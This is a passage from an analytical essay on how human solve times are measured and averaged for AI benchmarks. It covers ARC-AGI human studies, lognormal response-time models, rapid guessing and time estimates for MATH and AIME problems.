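The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The foundation tested the candidate puzzles on members of the public in San Diego. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that 407 people took part in 515 sessions. They worked alone at computers in a conference room, with at most 34 people at a time. After a short survey and a tutorial on the drawing tool, they were given randomly assigned puzzles. Each person received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved.

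Almost a third of the puzzles have more than one test grid, and the study counts attempts per test grid. People made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and succeeded in 8,277 (62%). That is about seven attempts and four or five successes per grid. The study is far larger than METR's, but a time for any single grid would come from about as many people as one of METR's ratings for its shortest questions.

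ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two tries. This is what the foundation means by its claim that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-2. The study's times cover every grid people attempted, including those from puzzles the foundation rejected, so the timed set differs somewhat from the published one.

### Four times for the same puzzles

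| Time | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 2.2 minutes | Median for solved test grids |
| 2.3 minutes | Median for all attempts at test grids |
| 2.7 minutes | Mean time "for task completion" |
| About 5 minutes | Average for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, as given in a later paper |

The first three figures come from Chollet and colleagues. A mean above the median is normal for solve times, since a few people take very long. The 2.7 minutes may or may not include failed attempts, because "completion" could mean finishing an attempt or solving the puzzle.

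The summary on ARC Prize's website, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), gives 2.3 minutes as the average time per task. The technical paper gives that number as the median time per test grid. The website also lists 1,417 puzzles, which works out to about 1.3 test grids per puzzle. A whole puzzle must therefore take longer than 2.3 minutes, though probably by less than 30%, since someone who has solved the first grid already knows the rule.

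The five-minute figure comes from the foundation's paper on its next benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The paper gives average times of about 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2 and 30 seconds for the original puzzles, but doesn't explain how the foundation arrived at either number. The 300 seconds can't be the average for the puzzles in the San Diego study. People made about 26 attempts per session, covering about 20 puzzles, which at five minutes each would take 100 minutes, longer than the session. At 2.7 minutes per test grid, the 26 attempts take 70 minutes, which fits into the session.

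The foundation may have meant only the harder puzzles, on which it scores AI systems, or it may have counted time spent on failed attempts. If 2.7 minutes is the mean for all attempts, people spent 2.7 / 0.62 ≈ 4.4 minutes for each grid solved, which is the success-adjusted time. If a model solved half of these puzzles, a researcher could rate it at anything from 2.2 to 5 minutes, depending on which published figure they used.

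### What counts as an attempt

Chollet and colleagues count a view of a puzzle as an attempt only if it lasts longer than five seconds. This excludes accidental clicks and puzzles that people skip right away. It hardly affects the median time for solved grids, because almost nobody can work out a puzzle and draw the answer in five seconds, but it raises the success rate and the median time for all attempts. If people had skipped another 1,000 grids within five seconds, counting those views would lower the success rate from 62% to 57%.

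An attempt still counts as failed if the person studies the puzzle for 20 seconds and then gives up. The threshold also works only for puzzles that take minutes. METR rates one of its software questions at three seconds, so the same rule would discard most correct answers to it.

Most people worked through the puzzles in order, but some went back to ones they hadn't solved, which could also distort the recorded times. If someone spent three minutes on a puzzle, left it, and solved it in one minute on returning, the software may have logged a three-minute failure and a one-minute success instead of a four-minute success.

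### Fast solvers and accurate solvers

People differed considerably in both speed and accuracy. Chollet and colleagues measured speed as puzzles solved per minute and accuracy as puzzles solved per attempt, and found that faster people tended to be more accurate. We would expect the opposite if most of the variation came from some people rushing and others taking care.

However, both measures depend on the number of puzzles solved. Suppose two people each attempt 26 puzzles in 90 minutes, and one solves 13 while the other solves 20. The second person is more accurate (77% against 50%) and also counts as faster (0.22 solved puzzles per minute against 0.14), even though both spent the same average time per attempt. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that accurate people need less time for a given puzzle. Testing that would require comparing different people's times on the same puzzle.

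Performance had no clear, statistically significant relationship with any background factor that people reported about themselves, including occupation, industry, technical experience, programming skill, mathematical background and how good they considered themselves at puzzles. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving. It also makes the times easier to interpret than METR's, some of which depended heavily on whether the solver already knew the code. But solvers still differ in speed, so a researcher who timed five people could happen to get five fast ones and be unable to tell from their jobs.

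How long a person takes on a puzzle may also depend on how many they have already done. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 of the original ARC puzzles to 220 online participants in random order. As the session went on, people began drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate.

### Paying people to skip

The $5 reward was meant to make people try hard, but in a session of fixed length it also gives them a reason to abandon difficult puzzles. In San Diego, people solved a test grid every 5.6 minutes on average. Someone who is stuck and thinks there is an even chance of solving the puzzle within another ten minutes can expect to earn $2.50 by staying, but up to about $9 by moving on, because ten minutes at the average pace yields nearly two solved grids.

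Kwa and colleagues acknowledged the same flaw in METR's payments to its contractors. ARC Prize later saw people act on this incentive when it tested ARC-AGI-3 with almost the same payments. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a small group of participants cycled quickly through the tasks, often dropping harder ones to attempt more of the easier ones. The foundation excluded their sessions and attributed the behaviour to a "misinterpretation of the incentive structure". That seems unfair, because the participants would have earned more this way if they had judged the difficulty correctly.

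Excluding the extreme cases doesn't help with people who skip only now and then. Suppose five people would need 2, 3, 4, 8 and 15 minutes to solve a puzzle. If everyone gives up after five minutes, only the first three solve it. The median solve time drops from 4 minutes to 3, and the geometric mean, which METR uses, drops from 4.9 to 2.9. The puzzle looks easier than it is, and a model that solves it gets too little credit. The success rate in this example is 60%, close to the 62% in the study, but we can't tell from the study's rate alone how many of the failed attempts would have succeeded with more time.

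### Online workers without a time limit

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) had already tested all 800 public puzzles of the original ARC on 1,729 people. Half the puzzles were in a training set and half in a harder evaluation set. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five random puzzles, with three tries at each. There was no time limit. Workers received $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen puzzle and adequately described its solution in writing.

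This scheme gives people little reason to skip to an easier puzzle, since each person gets at most five. It also rewards finishing quickly, because a worker who fails all five still gets $10. On the evaluation set, 242 of 946 people didn't finish, and LeGris and colleagues suggest difficulty and boredom among the possible reasons. Those who stayed solved 76% of the training puzzles and 64% of the evaluation puzzles within three tries.

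*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed these records and found that successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, and about 38% longer on the hardest puzzles. Many failures therefore seem to come from people who stopped early. Some people also worked for a long time and still failed. The median number of changes to the grid was 16 in the quickest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter.

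Across puzzles, failed attempts take longer than successful ones, because hard puzzles take longer and also produce more failures. When all attempts are pooled, this nearly cancels the opposite difference within individual puzzles, so successes and failures appear to take about the same time. This could also be why the medians for solved grids and for all attempts in the San Diego study are only 0.1 minutes apart. That small gap is not evidence that leaving out failures is harmless when estimating the time for an individual puzzle.

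### Separating thinking from drawing

H-ARC records each change a person made to the grid and when they made it, so it seems well suited to separating thinking from drawing. LeGris and colleagues measured the total time from seeing a puzzle to submitting the last answer, divided by the number of tries. It averaged 4 minutes 19 seconds on the training set and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the evaluation set. They estimated thinking time by adding up all pauses of at least five seconds between actions. This came to 1 minute 6 seconds and 1 minute 37 seconds respectively, about a quarter of the total each time.

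The remaining three quarters are not all drawing time. The thinking estimate covers only people who eventually solved the puzzle and leaves out the time they spent writing descriptions, while the total covers everyone. The five-second cutoff is also crude. Someone who pauses for four seconds before each of 30 clicks could be planning for two minutes, but the estimate counts none of it. It does count a longer pause to answer a message as thinking.

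People made about 30 recorded actions per try on the training set. At the standard times used earlier, pointing at a cell and clicking takes 1.3 seconds, so 30 actions take roughly 40 seconds. Adding the 66 seconds of thinking accounts for less than two minutes of the 4 minutes 19 seconds. Some of the rest must be short pauses, and some probably comes from the slower people who failed. A recorded action can also involve more than one movement. According to *ARCTraj* (2025), a later dataset of the same kind, H-ARC merges selecting a cell and changing its colour into one action, so the log doesn't record how long a person hesitated between them.

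Ahn and colleagues used a simpler measure, the time from the start of a puzzle to the first change on the grid. The mean was 22.3 seconds for 40 people supervised over a video call. For the 220 online participants, the median was 25.0 seconds and the mean was 52.7, with a standard deviation of more than 22 minutes, presumably because a few people left the page open and went away. People took longer to make the first change on harder puzzles, but difficulty was almost unrelated to grid size or the number of changes the answer required. So drawing adds time without making a puzzle harder, as extra text did in the long version of the pencil problem.

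The time before the first change isn't pure thinking time either. Many people begin by copying the input grid, which they can do before they know the rule, and others work out details as they draw. Still, the foundation's figure of 30 seconds for an original ARC puzzle may come from this measure, since it is close to the time people take before they start drawing and far below the four minutes that H-ARC's workers took on the same kind of puzzle.

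Language models have to write out the answer grid, much as people have to draw it. The average answer in H-ARC's evaluation set has 235 cells, so even an answer-only response can take hundreds of forward passes, each of which can use the cells already written. This gives a model more room for serial work than a three-digit answer does. The extra room matters for ARC-AGI-2, where some rules place objects one after another and each position depends on the one before.

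### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

For ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64 by 64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public in San Francisco, again in 90-minute sessions. (The paper reports 486 participants.) Participants received about $130 for taking part and $5 for each game they solved, and could play each game only once.

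The foundation scores players by the number of actions they take, where an action is a key press or click that the game responds to. It considered other measures of efficiency, including time and computing power, but chose actions because they can be compared directly between people and machines, unlike seconds of human thought and seconds of computation. Counting actions also penalises a system that tries options at random until something works. Reasoning between moves doesn't add to the count, and the game waits for the player, so quick reflexes and fast clicking bring no advantage.

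For each level of a game, the score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the number of actions the AI system took and *h* is the human baseline for that level. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. Originally, *h* was the action count of the second-best person. ARC Prize moved it to the median player after finding a level where one lucky early choice decided how few actions were possible.

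Counting moves avoids the problem of drawing time, but it also ignores thinking time. A person who thinks for five minutes and then makes ten moves gets the same score as one who makes ten moves in 20 seconds. The count also depends on which actions are included. ARCTraj's records of people solving ARC puzzles contain 208,721 actions if selecting cells counts as an action and 84,123 if it doesn't.

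The foundation recorded a median duration of 7.4 minutes for all attempts at a game, 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 minutes for unsuccessful ones. Successful players had to finish every level, while the others could stop at any point, so the shorter time for failures doesn't mean those games needed less thought.

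## Examination questions and the spread of response times

Computer-based examinations time very many people on the same questions, which often take a minute or so each. *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009) defines response time as the time between the question appearing on the screen and the response. This includes reading the question and clicking but not the general instructions, much like METR's timing of its shortest questions. Because so many people answer each question, examiners have been able to study how widely their times vary, which three or four baselines can't show.

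### A formula for one person on one question

Van der Linden (2006), in *A Lognormal Model for Response Times on Test Items*, proposed a formula that separates the question's contribution to a time from the person's:

$$\ln T_{ij} = \beta_i - \tau_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

*T* is the time that person *j* takes on question *i*. The time intensity β is the amount of work in the question, and τ is the person's speed, both on a logarithmic scale. The last term, ε, is noise from everything else that affects the time. It is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1/α, where α is the question's discriminating power. When α is high, people of equal speed take nearly equal times on the question.

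Suppose a question takes a person of average speed (τ = 0) 60 seconds, so that β = ln 60 ≈ 4.09. A fast solver with τ = 0.55 has an expected log time of 3.54, which corresponds to about 35 seconds. A slow solver with τ = −0.55 has an expected log time of 4.64, or about 104 seconds. If the noise in log time has a standard deviation of 0.43, about two-thirds of the time the fast solver takes between 23 and 53 seconds and the slow solver takes between 68 and 159. All these times double on a question that requires twice as much work.

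*Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) gives the times two college students took to answer the same 15 questions on quantitative and scientific reasoning. One took 3 to 47 seconds per question and the other took 9 to 117. Subtracting the first student's log time from the second's on each question cancels β, because both did the same question, and leaves the difference in speed plus noise. The differences average 0.64, so the second student typically took e^0.64 ≈ 1.9 times as long. On single questions the ratio ran from 0.7 to 8.3. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.61, and since each difference contains two people's noise, the standard deviation of one person's noise is 0.61/√2 ≈ 0.43, the figure in the example above.

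The lognormal model uses the logarithm of response times because the times are skewed: they can't fall below zero, but they can run to several minutes. Van der Linden (2006) found that the model fitted times very well on a test from the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, which the US military gives to recruits, while a normal distribution missed the long tail of slow answers. Sinharay and van Rijn (2020) describe the lognormal model as one of the most popular models of response times.

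The model fits less well at the fast end. Van der Linden noticed that some questions had slightly fewer very quick answers than it predicted, which he judged harmless for practical purposes. That is true of a question that takes a minute, but the misfit matters more when a question takes a few seconds. If the median time is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.7 on the log scale, the model predicts that about 6% of people answer in under a second, which is barely enough time to look at the options. One remedy is to subtract a minimum time for reading and clicking before taking logarithms.

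### Two results about averages

Let *s* be the standard deviation of log times across everyone who attempts a question. It combines differences in people's speed with noise. If the standard deviation is 0.55 for speed and 0.43 for noise, then *s* = √(0.55² + 0.43²) ≈ 0.7. METR's 25% gap between ordinary and geometric means implied nearly the same value, 0.67.

If the average log time is μ, the geometric mean is e^μ. This is also the median, because half of the log times lie below μ. *Does it matter if you answer slowly?* (2010) treats it as the characteristic time of an examination question. The ordinary mean is the average of e^x over the bell curve of log times *x*:

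$$E[T] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{x}\,\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2s^2}\,dx$$

Completing the square rewrites the combined exponent:

$$x-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2s^2} \;=\; \mu+\frac{s^2}{2}-\frac{(x-\mu-s^2)^2}{2s^2}$$

The terms μ and s²/2 don't depend on *x*, so they come out of the integral as the factor e^(μ + s²/2). What remains is a bell curve centred on μ + s², whose area is 1. Therefore

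$$E[T] = e^{\mu}\cdot e^{s^2/2}$$

For *s* = 0.7, the ordinary mean is e^0.245 ≈ 1.28 times the geometric mean, so a question with a geometric mean of 60 seconds has an ordinary mean of 77. The ordinary mean is higher because someone who takes twice as long as the typical person is 60 seconds slower, while someone who takes half as long is only 30 seconds faster. Two researchers with identical data can therefore publish times 28% apart, and readers can't reconcile them without knowing which average each used.

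The average of *n* independent log times has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. With three solvers and *s* = 0.7, that is 0.40, and e^0.40 ≈ 1.5. The geometric mean of three times is therefore within a factor of 1.5 of the true geometric mean in about two cases out of three.

| Solvers | Standard error as a factor | Range around 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 30–121 s |
| 3 | 1.5 | 40–90 s |
| 10 | 1.25 | 48–75 s |
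| 30 | 1.14 | 53–68 s |
| 100 | 1.07 | 56–64 s |

A researcher who wants a standard error of 10% needs about 54 solvers per question. Few benchmarks come close.

Averaging over many questions shrinks these errors, but only if different people time different questions. If the same three people time them all, averaging reduces the noise but not the error from those people being unusually fast or slow. With a standard deviation of 0.55 for speed, the average speed of three people has a standard error of 0.55/√3 ≈ 0.32. Every time on the benchmark is then too long or too short by the same factor, typically up to 1.4, and so is any time horizon fitted to those times.

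### Long questions and hard questions

METR's formula uses the logarithm of human time where item response theory uses difficulty. Van der Linden separates the two, and illustrates why with the sums 375 + 229 and 375 + 229 + 58 + 79. The second takes longer, but anyone who can add three-digit numbers will probably get both right. Time intensity measures how much processing a question needs, and difficulty measures how likely a person is to fail it.

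How closely the two go together depends on the examination. Van der Linden lists correlations between them from several studies that used his approach:

| Examination | Correlation of difficulty with time intensity |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, US armed services battery | 0.65 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.51 |
| Uniform CPA Exam, for US accountants | 0.30 |
| Quantitative section of the GMAT, for business schools | −0.33 |

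On three of the four, harder questions tended to take longer. On the GMAT section they tended to take less time, perhaps because people gave up on the hardest ones, though the correlation alone can't establish that. A language model that tended to miss the same GMAT questions as people would do better on the questions that took people longer, so its results would not fit METR's curve, in which success falls as human time rises.

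Even a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variation, so it is a loose guide to any single question. This hardly matters for ranking a few broad groups of tasks that range from seconds to hours. Among questions that all take about a minute, however, differences in human time are much less useful for predicting which ones people fail, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to predict a model's failures any better.

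### Trading speed for accuracy

Most people can answer faster if they accept more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and it means that a person has no single solve time for a question. Suppose someone gets 60% of a set of questions right at 20 seconds each and 90% right at 40 seconds each. The success-adjusted times (time divided by success rate) are closer together, at 33 and 44 seconds, but the second is still a third longer.

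Van der Linden describes each person's ability as a curve that falls as their speed rises. A more able person has a higher curve. During a test, people settle at a point on their curve that depends on how they understand the instructions, how tight the time limit seems and how they like to work. Examiners record the time at that point. Changing the time limit moves people along their curves, even if the questions and the people stay the same.

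He also insists that the trade-off happens within one person. An experimenter can demonstrate it only by making someone speed up or slow down and checking how often they are right. Comparing fast people with slow people doesn't test it, because they may have different trade-off curves. This is a second reason to be careful with the San Diego study of ARC puzzles, which found that faster people were also more accurate. That result is compatible with a strong trade-off in every participant.

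Across examinations, the correlation between speed and ability has ranged from −0.65 to 0.30. Van der Linden's explanation is that more able people manage their time better, hurrying when the limit is tight and slowing down when it is generous. So researchers who recruit skilled baseliners can't assume they will be fast, especially without time pressure.

In data from the CPA exam, the trade-off between speed and accuracy had only a tiny effect, so the times of wrong answers are still useful. Van der Linden reports that, after accounting for each person's speed and ability, the remaining link between being right and being quick amounted to an average shift of 0.47 seconds on questions that took about a minute. Leaving out wrong answers would mainly change which people are counted. In the ARC records that Wang reanalysed, by contrast, many failures seem to come from people who stopped early.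 Accountants who need to pass have more reason to keep working on a question than online workers with a guaranteed payment.

### Rapid guesses

Some answers come too quickly for the person to have worked on the question. These rapid guesses usually come near the end of high-stakes tests, when people run out of time, but they occur throughout low-stakes tests because some people have stopped trying.

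The faster of the two college students probably guessed on three questions in a row, though the student may have found them easy. After spending 14 to 47 seconds on each of ten questions and 12 seconds on an eleventh, the student spent 5, 3 and 4 seconds on the next three and got one of them right. The other student spent 9, 25 and 16 seconds on the same three questions and got two right.

Wise and Kong (2005) proposed a way to detect this. Examiners set a time threshold for a question, then count any answer given within that time as a rapid guess and any slower answer as an attempt to solve the question. A person's response time effort is the share of questions they attempted to solve. With a threshold of 5 seconds, the faster student's response time effort is 12 out of 15, or 80%. With a threshold of 3 seconds, it is 14 out of 15.

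The simplest way to separate rapid guesses from real attempts is to use one time threshold for the whole test, like the five-second rule in the San Diego study, but some questions take less time than others. Examiners can instead look at each question's distribution of response times, where rapid guesses and real attempts form two humps, and set the threshold at the dip between them. Examinations have enough solvers to find this dip, but AI benchmarks usually don't.

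Guesses lower a geometric mean more than an ordinary one. Suppose that 10% of people guess after 3 seconds on a question that takes everyone else a geometric mean of 60 seconds, with *s* = 0.7. The ordinary mean falls 10%, from 77 seconds to 69, and the geometric mean falls 26%, from 60 to 44. The geometric mean is less sensitive to very slow solvers than the ordinary mean, but more sensitive to very fast ones. For the two students, leaving out the three suspicious questions cuts the estimated difference in speed from a factor of 1.9 to 1.6.

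Thresholds also stop working as questions get shorter. If guesses cluster around 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, and solving takes about 60 seconds, a threshold of 10 seconds removes nearly all the guesses and only about 0.5% of the real attempts. If solving takes 6 seconds, the distributions of guesses and real attempts overlap, and a threshold of 4 seconds discards 28% of the real attempts and keeps 24% of the guesses. For questions this short, it is better to ask for a typed answer, which a guesser will almost never get right, and drop the wrong answers.

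### Predicting times without timing anyone

Timing people is expensive, so test developers want to predict a question's difficulty and response time from its text. In 2024, a workshop on language technology in education ran a competition (a "shared task") to predict both for multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE).

Difficulty was hard to predict. The winning system's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the real difficulties, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, and a typical error of 0.299 on the difficulty scale. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that a simple regression on surface features of the USMLE questions did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.23 and the same error. Adding language models' judgments of which of two questions is harder raised the correlation to 0.425.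 Adding measures from models that answered the questions raised it to 0.447, about as good as direct judgments from Claude Opus 5, a much stronger commercial model. This is a large improvement on 2024, but most of the ordering is still unexplained.

Response time should be easier to predict, because a large part of it is reading. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length alone had a correlation of 0.669 with the time people took. Compared with guessing the average time for every question, a predictor with a correlation of *r* multiplies the typical error by √(1 − r²), which here is 0.74. If the average times of different questions have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, predicting from length reduces the typical error from 30 seconds to 22. For questions of about a minute, that is roughly as precise as timing three people.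 But if the aim is to measure reasoning, a prediction from length is precise about the wrong thing, as the two versions of the pencil problem showed.

Language models can also guess times directly. *Path to Intelligence* (2025) gave one examples of people's response times and had it predict others. The typical error was 27.2 time steps (the experiment's own unit, not seconds) after one example and 10.1 after two, and it stayed between 6 and 8 from four examples on. The first few examples brought most of the improvement, presumably by teaching the model the scale of the answers. The method is therefore an anchored estimate, a guess made by comparison with a few timed cases.

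For longer tasks, including reference points in the prompt wasn't enough to make models' time estimates accurate. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used such a prompt to ask GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro how many minutes an expert would need for various tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, both models' estimates were so close together that they barely separated long tasks from shorter ones. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, both models ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times.

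Liu and colleagues' own method never looks at the text of a task. It estimates each task's difficulty *b* from which AI models solve it, using item response theory, and then converts difficulty into time with a straight line:

$$\ln h = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept}$$

The line fitted to METR's 170 tasks accounted for 81% of the variation in log human time, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times fell between half and twice the recorded human time. A single solver's time would be less accurate by that standard, because with *s* = 0.7 it falls within a factor of two of the geometric mean in only about two-thirds of cases.

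The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, whose difficulty they can't estimate reliably. The line also accounts for only 45% of the variation on Cybench, where human times run from under five minutes to over a day. Questions that take people a few seconds are also a problem. Nearly every recent model solves METR's shortest ones, and a question that all models solve gives little information about how much easier it is than the next.

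The larger problem is that inferring human times from model failures is circular. Tasks that models fail get long times by construction, so finding that models fail long tasks is not a discovery. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this because METR's baselines fix the scale, but only within the range of those baselines. The models in their data also had tools and many turns to work in, so the estimates measure difficulty for a model that can write things down. A question may be easy for such a model but hard for the same model in an answer-only response, and the inferred human time would not reflect that.

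## Contest mathematics timed by one person or inferred from the time limit

Examiners time thousands of people on a question, but most AI benchmarks include no human solve times. In July 2025, Thomas Kwa of METR compared time horizons in software with those in other domains, including mathematics, science and computer use. He timed himself on one mathematics benchmark and estimated solve times for another from the contest's time limit.

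### Twenty-eight problems and one solver

MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave each problem a difficulty level from 1 to 5, following the contest-training website Art of Problem Solving (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). The first few problems of a contest for younger pupils are often level 1, and problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are level 5. The levels are relative to the subject, so a level-1 problem in precalculus may take much longer than one in prealgebra.

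Kwa timed himself on 28 problems without a calculator and got 24 right. He then fitted a lognormal distribution to the times at each of the five levels, as examiners do for response times, and adjusted the results for his success rate.

Fitting a distribution of solve times to each level saves work, because no individual problem needs its own time. A researcher who knows what share of level-3 problems a model solves can average METR's curve over the level-3 distribution and find the horizon that gives the same share. The spread of times within a level matters little. If a level's problems typically take one minute and their log times have a standard deviation of 0.7, a model with a four-minute horizon should solve about 75% of them, compared with 77% if every problem took exactly one minute.

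The 28 problems average fewer than six per level. With the same standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of a level's typical time is about a factor of 1.3. That is small enough to distinguish level 1 from level 5, but two neighbouring levels could easily come out in the wrong order. Kwa's overall success rate of 86% is compatible with a true rate of 69% to 94%, and one mistake changes a single level's rate by almost 20 percentage points.

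Timing more problems would reduce these errors, but not the error from Kwa being faster or slower than a typical person. If people's speeds vary as much as in the examination example, that error is typically a factor of up to 1.7, and it is the same on every level. One solver's times can therefore give a fair idea of how much longer level 5 takes than level 1, and of how fast models improve from year to year, but not of how many minutes either level takes a typical person.

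Hendrycks and colleagues' test of six university students suggests how much solve times depend on the solver. Each student had one hour for 20 random problems, with all calculations by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and three others got 13, 14 and 15. Two got 18: a regular competitor in the US national olympiad and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), who lost points only through small arithmetic errors. If everyone used the full hour, each correct answer took the weakest student 7.5 minutes on average and the strongest two 3.3. The real gap is probably larger, since the strongest may have finished early. Kwa's score of 86% is between those of the middle three students and the two olympiad competitors, so his times are probably those of a strong solver.

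Credentials only roughly predict who will do well. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, recruited five teams of five people. The best team consisted of mathematics students with some olympiad experience, including one IMO silver medal. It beat both a team with two IMO gold medallists and a team of researchers with PhDs. If *Soohak* had recruited only one of these teams, the human score would have depended on which one it picked.

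### Adding the time of failed attempts

Kwa's adjustment for his success rate turns a solve time into a success-adjusted time, the expected total human time until someone solves the problem. Suppose that people attempt a problem one after another until one of them succeeds. Each succeeds with probability *p*. A successful attempt takes *T*ₛ on average and a failed one *T*_f. The first person either solves the problem or uses up *T*_f and leaves the next person where the first one started, so the expected total *E* satisfies

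$$E = p\,T_s + (1-p)(T_f + E)$$

Solving for *E* gives

$$E = T_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,T_f$$

The fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is the expected number of failures before the first success. If half the people who try a problem solve it, taking 3 minutes on average, and the other half give up after 6 minutes, the success-adjusted time is 3 + 1 × 6 = 9 minutes.

Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) use this formula in *COCO* to compare optimisation algorithms, some of whose runs never reach their target. They estimate *E* by dividing the total time of all runs, including failures, by the number of successes. A common shortcut is *T*/*p*, an average time divided by the success rate. It is exact if *T* is the mean over all attempts. If *T* covers only the successes, the shortcut assumes that successful and failed attempts take similar times, an assumption that *Greedy Restart Schedules* (2025) states explicitly.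 For Kwa's MATH problems, dividing by 24/28 lengthens the times by about 17%.

The adjustment helps because it accounts for difficulty that solve time alone does not reflect. If 20% of people solve one problem in 2 minutes and 95% solve another in 3, the first has the shorter solve time but a success-adjusted time of 10 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for the second.

However, the result depends on when people give up. The five people in the ARC example would need 2, 3, 4, 8 and 15 minutes. If everyone stops after 5 minutes, three succeed, the five spend 19 minutes in total, and the success-adjusted time is 6.3 minutes, close to the 6.4-minute mean of their full times. If everyone stops after 3.5 minutes, only two succeed, and the success-adjusted time rises to 7.8 minutes. Hansen and colleagues warn that a time limit imposed for testing probably makes the result too pessimistic when fewer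 than half of the attempts succeed.

The derivation also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. That is reasonable if a different person makes each attempt. But Kwa was the only solver, and he may miss the same four problems again, while the adjustment assumes he missed them by chance.

Psychologists use nearly the same ratio, called the inverse efficiency score, which is the average time of correct responses divided by the proportion correct. Townsend and Ashby, who introduced it, warned against using it where people may be trading speed for accuracy. Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present*, simulated such trade-offs in several ways. In all but the simplest simulations, every measure he tested that combines speed and accuracy changed when the simulated people merely became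 hastier or more careful.

### Fifteen times from one time limit

AIME gives contestants 180 minutes for 15 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. An average of 12 minutes per problem is easy to work out, but METR's curve needs to know which problems are shorter and which are longer. Kwa assumed that the times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and that the longest is five times the shortest. Each problem then takes longer than the one before by the same factor *r*, where *r*¹⁴ = 5, so *r* ≈ 1.122. If the first problem takes *a* minutes, the total is

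$$a\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{14}) = a\,\frac{r^{15}-1}{r-1} \approx 37.8\,a = 180$$

This gives *a* ≈ 4.8 minutes for the shortest problem and 24 for the longest.

Kwa also had to assume success rates, and he chose them for a solver who scores about 10. The rates of such a solver must add up to 10 over the 15 problems, so they average two-thirds, and they should be higher for the short problems than for the long ones. A straight line from 95% on the shortest to 38% on the longest meets these conditions. The table uses that line as an illustration, with *T*/*p* for the adjustment, and shows what happens if the longest problem takes ten times as long as the shortest instead of five:

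| Problem | Time, ratio 5 | Time, ratio 10 | Success rate | Adjusted, ratio 5 | Adjusted, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 4.8 min | 3.0 min | 95% | 5.0 min | 3.1 min |
| Middle | 10.6 min | 9.4 min | 67% | 16 min | 14 min |
| Longest | 24 min | 30 min | 38% | 62 min | 78 min |

The ratio barely affects the middle of the range, so it also barely affects the horizon of a model that solves about half of the problems. It matters a good deal for a model that solves only the one or two easiest problems, because the rating of the shortest problem drops by more than a third. Models that answer without written reasoning are more likely to solve so few.

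The choice of solver has a larger effect. Someone who scores 5 has an average success rate of one-third, so the middle problem would take about 32 minutes instead of 16, although the time limit and the problems are the same. The organisers choose the time limit, and if they had allowed four hours, every rating would be a third longer. Because the method assumes that contestants use the whole time, it doesn't distinguish a solver who finishes in two hours from one who is still working when the time runs out.

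AIME problems also appear in MATH, so a researcher could check the solve times inferred from the contest's time limit by timing a few people on those problems.

In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa described horizons in mathematics as "fairly similar" to those in software. But METR's software ratings leave out failed attempts, while the AIME ratings include an allowance for them. The research institute Epoch AI notes that METR's baseliners succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks. If failures lasted as long as successes, counting them would raise a one-hour rating to two hours. The comparison is therefore only good to within a factor of about two, which is still informative when horizons in other domains differ by much more.

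### Two-minute tasks on a computer

*OSWorld* (2024) has 369 tasks on a working computer, in programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Computer science students who hadn't used the software before attempted every task. The median time was 112 seconds, and they completed 72% of the tasks correctly. On 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the median was 35 seconds and the success rate was 88%.

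If successes and failures both take 112 seconds, *OSWorld*'s success-adjusted time is 112/0.7236 ≈ 155 seconds, and WebArena's is 40 seconds. If only successes take 112 seconds, *OSWorld*'s figure rises to 198 seconds when failures take twice as long and falls to 133 when they take half as long. The formula requires means, but 112 seconds is a median. Many of the tasks took 15 minutes or more, so the mean is probably much higher.

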